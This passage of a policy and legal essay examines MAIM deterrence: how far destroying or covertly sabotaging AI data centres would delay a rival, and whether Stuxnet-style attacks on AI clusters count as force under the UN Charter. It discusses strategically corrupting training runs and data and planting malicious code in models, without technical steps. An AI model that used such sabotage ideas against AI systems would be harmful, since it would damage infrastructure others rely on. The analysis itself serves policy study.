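Destroying data centres achieves little, as simple arithmetic shows. Suppose a country's computing capacity would have grown 3.3-fold a year, as Epoch AI estimates the world's has since 2022, and an attack destroys 90 percent of it. The table shows how far behind schedule the country's capacity would be.

| Time since the attack | If all planned new chips arrive | If only half arrive |
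|---|---|---|
| None | 23 months | 23 months |
| 6 months | 7 months | 13 months |
| 1 year | 3 months | 10 months |
| 2 years | 1 month | 8 months |

If all the new chips arrive, capacity after a year is 3.3 − 0.9 = 2.4 times what it was just before the attack. Without the attack, the country would have reached that level after about nine months, so it is about three months behind.

These figures measure chips and don't capture lost research. A laboratory that spends six months with very few chips misses experiments, and new chips alone do not make up for them. The 2026 model accounts for this by linking software progress to computing power, though the link is hard to estimate.

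The last column tests the model's most doubtful assumption, that the country keeps building as planned. The model's author admits that investors and insurers would be reluctant to pay for more targets, but thinks the government might step in. Events in the Gulf support the worry about investors. The Council on Foreign Relations reports that insurance costs are rising there and that Stargate UAE, a huge planned AI campus that Iran has threatened, is reportedly under review. If half the planned chips never arrived, the country would still be about eight months behind after two years.

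#### Pooling the surviving chips

A government could also reduce the delay by giving the surviving chips to its best laboratory. The model assumes that the leading company gets 90 percent of them and uses them all for AI research. This nearly cancels the effect of the medium attack. After some of the lighter attacks, the company ends up with more computing power than it would have had without the attack.

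A hypothetical example shows how an attack could destroy most of a country's chips but reduce the leading company's research capacity much less. Suppose the company has a fifth of the country's chips and uses 60 percent of them for research, which is 12 percent of the national total. An attack then destroys 90 percent of the country's chips. If the company gets nine-tenths of the remaining chips and uses them all for research, it has 9 percent of the original total for research, a quarter less than before.

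The model probably underestimates how hard it would be for the government to pool the surviving chips. They would be in many buildings, and Google's, Amazon's and Nvidia's need different software. Even identical chips cannot easily train one AI model together without a fast network between them. The government would also be taking chips from companies and public services that had just lost most of theirs. Pooling would help, but it might take months to arrange.

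#### Does the model apply to cyber sabotage?

This estimate is at most a rough guide to the delay covert sabotage could cause, because it covers only physical destruction. Covert sabotage of a training run leaves the chips intact, and the laboratory can use them again once its engineers have removed the cause. If destroying 90 percent of a country's chips leaves its capacity only three months behind a year later, one spoiled run is unlikely to hold the country back for long.

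Covert sabotage does have an advantage over a physical attack, however. A government that hasn't noticed the sabotage won't pool its chips and rebuild, as it would know to do after being bombed, and the attacker may be able to spoil another run. Repeating the sabotage depends on keeping it secret, because a laboratory that discovers the attack can close off the attacker's way in.

### The chance of a six-month delay

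Delaney's *Crucial considerations in ASI deterrence* estimates how likely MAIM is to work if the United States is ahead and China tries to stop it. (ASI stands for artificial superintelligence.) It breaks the argument into three claims, each assuming the previous ones are true.

| Claim | Delaney's probability |
|---|---|
| China expects to become almost powerless if only the United States has superintelligence | About 70% |
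| China responds with attacks that delay American AI by at least six months | About 60% |
| The United States backs down rather than risk a world war | About 60% |

Multiplying these gives about 25 percent. Multiplying only the first two gives 42 percent, the chance that China is afraid enough to attack and causes a six-month delay, whether or not the United States then backs down.

Delaney's 60 percent for the second claim covers cyberattacks, unattributed physical sabotage, the killing of researchers, missile strikes and nuclear explosions. He thinks China is much more likely to use the milder methods, but does not say how likely each is to cause six months' delay. The figure for cyberattacks alone must be lower than 60 percent, possibly much lower.

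If a training run takes 90 days, an attacker relying on corruption alone would have to spoil two whole runs in a row to cause a six-month delay. Nobody could notice until the end of each run, and the engineers would be looking for problems after the first. Destroying the cluster would cause the delay more reliably, unless the laboratory could move to another one.

Delaney also suggests a way to hold a country back without delaying training. China could hide malicious code in an American model, or merely claim that it had, and the US government might then not trust the model with military work. A false claim would take China almost no effort, while the laboratory might have to spend another 90 days retraining the model from trusted copies of its code and data to be sure it was clean. But a claim without evidence might not persuade anyone, and to make it China would have to admit to trying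 to sabotage American AI.

### What a few months are worth

Iran could absorb a delay of a few months in a programme lasting many years, but a similar delay might decide which country leads in AI, depending on how far ahead the leader is. Wildeford and Delaney estimated the American lead in 2025 at about six months. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* estimated that the United States had ten times as much computing power as China, which it equated to a lead of one to two years. A six-month delay to all American AI would eliminate the whole lead on the first estimate and a quarter to a half of it on the second.

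But China would have to delay all the leading American laboratories. If it spoiled one company's training run, another American company might take the lead, and the gap between the two countries would hardly change. Stuxnet's makers, by contrast, could slow most of Iran's programme by attacking one site. Sabotage would set a country back more if it had concentrated its best chips and researchers in a single project, as a government might do if it took superintelligence seriously.

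The value of six months also depends on how fast AI is improving. Delaney points out that the size of the gap in capabilities matters, and that there is no exact threshold that makes a country supreme if it arrives a week early. If AI systems were rapidly improving their successors, six months could mean a very large gap. If progress were steadier, the country behind would have more chance to catch up before its rival could use the advantage.

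A state that wanted time to negotiate would need a longer delay than one that only wanted to overtake its rival. Governments might take years to agree on rules for inspecting AI projects, as they did with the Iran nuclear deal. Open attacks would make the talks harder by convincing each government that the other was an enemy, and covert sabotage would avoid this only while it stayed secret.

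## Whether Stuxnet was a use of force or an armed attack in law

The United Nations Charter sets two thresholds for violence between states. Article 2(4) prohibits the threat or use of force, and Article 51 preserves a state's right to defend itself "if an armed attack occurs". Most governments and lawyers count only the gravest uses of force as armed attacks. A state that suffers a lesser use of force is the victim of an illegal act but may not respond with force. It can complain to the Security Council or take countermeasures, which are normally unlawful steps that a state may take to make a wrongdoer stop. If Stuxnet was a lesser use of force, its makers violated the Charter, but Iran had no right to attack them in response.

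The gap between a use of force and an armed attack dates from 1986, when the International Court of Justice ruled on American support for rebels in Nicaragua. The court held that arming and training the rebels was a use of force, but merely funding them was not. It distinguished armed attacks from lesser uses of force by their "scale and effects". A "mere frontier incident" was not an armed attack, but the court did not say how much damage would amount to one.

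The United States does not accept that there is a gap between a use of force and an armed attack. CCDCOE's *Self defence*, from NATO's cyber defence research centre in Estonia, calls the United States an outlier for arguing that any illegal use of force entitles the victim to use force in self-defence. On this view, if Stuxnet was an illegal use of force, Iran could have responded with necessary and proportionate force. The United States reportedly helped build Stuxnet, but its view of the law would have given Iran the most freedom to retaliate.

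### Schmitt's factors

No treaty defines force. In 1999 Michael Schmitt, an American professor of international law, suggested predicting how governments would classify a cyber operation by asking how closely it resembled armed force. He listed several factors to consider, which have no legal standing of their own. *Stuxnet, Schmitt Analysis, and the Cyber “Use-of-Force” Debate* (Foltz, 2012) applied seven of them to Stuxnet.

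| Factor | What makes an operation look like force | Foltz's view of Stuxnet |
|---|---|---|
| Severity | Physical harm | Yes, though the damage was limited and endangered nobody |
| Immediacy | Harm that comes too fast for a peaceful settlement | No, the damage took weeks or months |
| Directness | A short chain from the act to the harm | Yes |
| Invasiveness | Intrusion into a state's protected systems | Yes, it crossed a border and an air gap |
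| Measurability | Harm that outsiders can identify and count | Yes, despite the high normal failure rate |
| Presumptive legitimacy | No general acceptance of such acts, unlike spying or propaganda | Yes, though UN sanctions on Iran weaken the point |
| Responsibility | Close involvement of a state | Probably, judging by the design |

Foltz concluded that most states would call Stuxnet a use of force, but two parts of his analysis need updating. The harm was harder to measure than he thought, since specialists still disagree about its extent. The evidence that states were responsible is now much stronger. Later lists of criteria add military character, and the evidence on that is mixed. The US National Security Agency belongs to the Defense Department, but Natanz was officially a civilian plant.

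Foltz also noticed that severity could almost alone determine whether an operation counts as force. He imagined a Stuxnet that made the centrifuges run inefficiently instead of breaking them. The other factors would be about the same, yet he thought it debatable whether other states would call this force. Sabotage that only makes an AI model perform badly raises the same problem.

### The Tallinn Manual

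The Tallinn Manual, published in 2013, is a guide to how international law applies to cyber operations. NATO's research centre convened the experts who wrote it, and Schmitt directed them. The manual is not legally binding, but several governments have since adopted its central test, under which a cyber operation is a use of force if its scale and effects are comparable to those of a physical act that counts as one. Schmitt told The Washington Times (2013) that the experts all agreed that Stuxnet was an act of force but disagreed about whether it was severe enough to be an armed attack.

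They agree because Stuxnet broke centrifuges, and the manual treats destroying or damaging objects as clearly a use of force. Roscini (2014), in *Cyber Operations as Nuclear Counterproliferation Measures*, came to the same conclusion, provided that someone proved the damage. Other tests do not require that proof. CCDCOE's *Use of force*, a collection of national positions, quotes Israel's view that a cyber operation can be force if it is "expected to cause physical damage". By that standard, code designed to break rotors would count even if it had failed.

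Some of the experts thought Stuxnet was also an armed attack. The best argument for this is the number of machines, since few governments would describe the bombing of 1,000 centrifuges as a frontier incident. The experts also agreed that a series of related incidents by the same attacker could together count as an armed attack, and Stuxnet's makers attacked repeatedly for years. Foltz adds that the attackers took as much care to avoid collateral damage as the laws of war require, which suggests they saw the operation as equivalent to an armed attack. This inference is weak because precise targeting also helped keep the code hidden.

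On the other side, Stuxnet hurt nobody, and Iran soon installed new machines and went on enriching uranium. Roscini thinks Stuxnet arguably fell short of an armed attack. It is a borderline case, and the court's test is too vague to settle it.

Even if Stuxnet had clearly been an armed attack, that might not have given Iran much legal basis for responding with force. Self-defence has to be necessary to stop an attack or prevent another, and it must follow within a reasonable time, or it becomes retaliation. By the time Iran understood what had happened, it could protect itself by cleaning its computers instead of using force. Victims who discover a covert attack late will often be in the same position.

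### Iran's response

Iran said little about Stuxnet's legal status. It admitted finding the worm but denied serious damage and did not claim to have suffered an armed attack. The International Court of Justice had said in the Nicaragua case that the victim must declare that it has been attacked. Colonel Gary Brown, then the senior lawyer at US Cyber Command, complained that Iran's "non-position" had wasted an unusually well-documented case.

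Roscini points out that Iran eventually protested. In September 2012 its foreign minister told the UN that such attacks were "nuclear terrorism" and a grave violation of the Charter, and urged the Security Council to act against the states responsible. The speech didn't use the terms "use of force" or "armed attack". Iranian diplomats at the UN cited Article 2(4) a few months later, but in a newspaper article. As late as 2021, Brazil said that no state was generally understood to have accused another of breaking the ban on force by cyberattack.

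Another legal scholar, David Fidler, took the muted international reaction as a sign that states did not think the rules on the use of force applied to Stuxnet. Roscini replied that silence cannot count as consent when nobody has admitted the act or defended it as legal. Governments had other reasons to keep quiet. Some were glad of any delay to Iran's programme, some lacked reliable information, and some wanted to carry out similar operations themselves.

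### Possible defences

Since no government has admitted to Stuxnet, none has had to justify it, and lawyers have worked out the possible defences themselves.

#### Anticipatory self-defence

The usual test for striking before being attacked comes from an American protest over the *Caroline*, a steamer that British forces destroyed in 1837. It requires a need for self-defence that leaves "no choice of means, and no moment for deliberation". Most of the Tallinn experts accepted a looser version, under which a state may use its last chance to defend itself, even well before the attack, but only if the other side has clearly committed to attacking.

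Iran had no nuclear weapon when Stuxnet was active, and nobody has shown that it had decided to use one. Roscini argues that even acquiring nuclear weapons is not an armed attack. The claim of self-defence therefore fails under the looser version of the doctrine too, unless a government held secret evidence that Iran had decided to attack.

#### Countermeasures

A countermeasure has to respond to an earlier violation of international law. Iran had supplied one by ignoring Security Council orders to stop enriching uranium. Roscini found several other obstacles:

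- Countermeasures may not involve force. A minority of the Tallinn experts would allow a limited amount, but most would not.
- Only a state that the violation has injured clearly has the right to take them. Roscini doubts that Iran's conduct injured the United States in this sense. Israel's case is weaker still, since it has not joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty.
- The injured state should normally first demand that the violation stop, announce countermeasures and offer to negotiate. Nobody gave Iran notice of Stuxnet.
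- The effects should be reversible as far as possible, and a shattered rotor is not.

Stuxnet did meet one requirement of this defence well, because its payload acted only against its intended target. Roscini also concedes that a duty to give notice is unrealistic for covert operations. But if Stuxnet broke the centrifuges, the ban on force is enough to defeat the defence.

#### Security Council resolutions

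Enforcing the Security Council's resolutions is a poor legal excuse for Stuxnet, though a good political one. The Council had imposed sanctions under Article 41 of the UN Charter, which covers measures short of force. No resolution authorised states to use "all necessary means", the standard phrase for permitting force, and Russia and other members said in debates that the resolutions did not allow force. Foltz notes that Stuxnet's aim matched several of the resolutions, which may explain why governments were reluctant to condemn it.

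### Three kinds of damage to an AI cluster

The law on physical damage is fairly clear. Much of what a saboteur could do to an AI cluster would leave the hardware intact, and on this governments disagree. Their published positions include:

| State | View of cyber operations that cause no physical damage |
|---|---|
| France, 2019 | Could be force, depending on the attacker, target and effects; substantial economic damage could even be an armed attack |
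| Netherlands, 2019 | A very serious financial or economic impact might be force |
| Israel, 2020 | Force means expected damage, injury or death, though the question may need more study |
| Norway, 2021 | Severe disruption of power, telecommunications or banking could be force |
| Italy, 2021 | Controversial, but calling it force could be justified when essential services stop |
| Singapore, 2021 | A long outage of critical infrastructure might be an armed attack |

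More states have since given their views, but the question remains unsettled. The National (2026) reported in August that more than 100 had published views on cyber operations and international law. A UN working group that finished in July 2025 considered a sentence on when a cyber operation amounts to a use of force, but removed it after objections. The European Union adopted a common declaration in November 2024, but *A legal map of cyberspace* notes that the declaration does not affect member states' national positions.

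#### Burned-out hardware

Code that destroyed processors would be a use of force for the same reason Stuxnet was, and it could more easily be an armed attack. At Malone's price, 1,000 centrifuges were worth $20 million, while the chips in a 100,000-chip cluster are worth about $4 billion. Italy requires "significant physical damage" for an armed attack, and Finland requires "substantial material damage". The loss of such a cluster would probably meet both standards even if nobody was hurt.

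Sabotage that ruined a few server racks would probably not be an armed attack under the majority view. The United States could still claim a right of self-defence, because it recognises no gap between the thresholds for a use of force and an armed attack. A Chinese planner who intended mild damage to an American data centre therefore could not rely on the majority view to rule out an armed response.

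#### A wiped cluster

Suppose instead that an attacker erased the software, data and checkpoints but left the chips working. A laboratory with no copies elsewhere might lose months of work.

Norway and Italy would consider what else had stopped working because of the attack. A cluster used only for training does not yet provide anyone with a service, so wiping it would not shut down a bank or hospital, and under most of the positions in the table it would probably not be force. It might be if the same data centre also ran essential services, or if the financial loss was large enough to destabilise a national economy. If the United States adopted the American Security Project's proposal to designate AI data centres as critical infrastructure, it could more easily argue that wiping one was force, but other governments would not have to agree.

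A similar dispute exists in the law that applies during war. UNIDIR (2026), the UN's disarmament research institute, found that states disagree about whether an operation that only disables a system counts as an "attack" under the rules that protect civilians.

#### A model that comes out worse

If sabotage causes a laboratory to finish a training run with a disappointing model, nothing has broken or stopped. Most of Schmitt's factors count against calling such sabotage a use of force. The harm is slow and hard to measure, and the laboratory's own mistakes could have caused some of it. The intrusion would be serious, but ordinary spying also involves serious intrusion.

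In the Lieber Institute's *Attacking Big Data*, the American law professors Gary Corn and Eric Talbot Jensen consider the similar question of whether the United States could lawfully corrupt the data China uses to develop AI. They think such operations are unlikely to be a use of force. France might disagree if the AI model was for military use, because it says penetrating military systems to weaken French defences could be a use of force even without physical effects.

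### Sovereignty and non-intervention

An operation below the threshold of force can still break other rules. Roscini regards an attack like Stuxnet as at least a violation of the target's sovereignty, meaning its authority over what happens on its territory. The Tallinn experts could not agree whether planting malware that causes no physical damage violates sovereignty. The United States took the view in 2016 that remote operations on devices in another country are not automatically illegal, particularly if they have little or no effect (Visek 2024, *International Law and Cyberspace*). Spoiling a training run that cost hundreds of millions of dollars is hard to describe as having little effect, so a state that did this would have a weak answer to a complaint about sovereignty, even if it could plausibly deny using force.

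An act breaks the rule against intervention only if it is coercive and concerns something a state is entitled to decide for itself, such as its political system or economic policy. Corn and Jensen argue that the purpose of corrupting data matters more than the corruption. The act might be coercive if the United States meant to dictate China's choices or deprive it of a protected right, but a narrower operation might not be. Corn and Jensen conclude that carefully designed sabotage could avoid breaking any rule. They leave sovereignty out of this short analysis, so their conclusion is stronger than the unsettled law supports.

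Coercion is a hard test to apply to secret sabotage, because a government that blames its own engineers for a bad model has not knowingly given in to anyone. An open threat to spoil the next model unless the government changes its policy is much more clearly coercive. MAIM depends on such threats, so its deterrent version may be harder to defend under this rule than the secret sabotage it borrows from Stuxnet.

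### Private data centres

Iran's government ran Natanz, while companies own most large AI data centres. But a state's sovereignty covers all property on its territory, public or private, as Schmitt and Watts explain. Destroying a company's data centre in Texas could therefore still be a use of force against the United States. The right of self-defence would belong to the American government, not the company.

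Ownership matters more for the rule against intervention. Corn and Jensen say ownership may affect whether the target falls within the matters reserved to the state. A company's chatbot is less obviously a matter of state policy than a model a government has ordered for its armed forces.

The location of the cluster also matters. If a foreign state burned out an American company's cluster in the United Arab Emirates, the Emirates would be the direct victim. The Tallinn experts found no clear rule on whether damage to private property abroad is an attack on the owner's country. They thought it depended on the extent of the damage and on whether the attacker had chosen the target for its nationality. American companies are building large clusters in the Gulf, so the question may arise in practice.

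Article 2(4) also binds only states. A company that sabotaged a rival for commercial reasons would commit a crime under national law but would not break the Charter unless it acted for a government.

### A bid for AI dominance as an "act of war"

Hendrycks and Khoja argue that pursuing dominance through superintelligence "can be considered an act of war", and that threatening to sabotage such a project can be proportionate self-defence. This is a plausible prediction of how frightened governments would react, but a weak legal argument. The legal question is whether building superintelligence is an armed attack or shows that one is imminent, since the Charter does not use "act of war" as its test. Training a model at home does no damage in other countries. In the Nicaragua case, the court also said that international law limits a state's weapons only through rules the state has accepted. Corn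 and Jensen considered Chinese AI development in general and thought it extremely unlikely to count as force or an imminent armed attack.

The best reply relies on the looser test for anticipatory self-defence. If superintelligence would soon make resistance impossible, the months before its completion might be a rival's last chance to defend itself. But the test also requires a clear commitment to attack, and wanting to be far stronger than everyone else is not enough. A leader who announced a plan to use superintelligence to disarm other countries would come much closer to meeting that requirement. Hendrycks and Khoja say that rivals could not trust assurances of peaceful use. They may be right, but the same reasoning would justify attacking any country that was about to gain a decisive weapon, and the Tallinn experts rejected preventive strikes against states that have not decided to attack.

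Loss of control over an AI is a different danger, because no government would be planning an attack. A state that acted to prevent it might plead necessity, which can excuse breaking a rule when that is the only way to stop a grave and imminent peril. The plea rarely succeeds. It does not require earlier wrongdoing by the other state, but the act must not seriously harm that state's essential interests. The Tallinn experts thought it highly uncertain whether necessity could ever permit force. The plea might excuse briefly interrupting a runaway project more easily than destroying a country's data centres.

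Countermeasures would be harder to justify than they were against Iran. The Security Council had ordered Iran to stop enriching uranium, but neither the Council nor any general treaty forbids building superintelligence. If states adopted the inspection agreements that Hendrycks and Khoja want, breaking one could give the other parties a lawful reason to respond, though still without force.

The Charter also prohibits threats of force. The International Court of Justice held in 1996 that threatening force is illegal whenever using it in the same circumstances would be. A state that announces it will destroy a data centre if the owner crosses a red line is probably making such a threat, unless self-defence would justify the attack. Merely preparing to sabotage data centres is not a threat in this sense. Under MAIM, states are meant to make their escalation ladders clear, and announcing the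 destructive steps would conflict with the prohibition.

The norms could still change as Hendrycks and Khoja expect, since international law changes when enough states act in a new way and claim a right to do so. But secret sabotage like Stuxnet contributes little to such a change, because the states that carry it out neither admit it nor claim it was legal.
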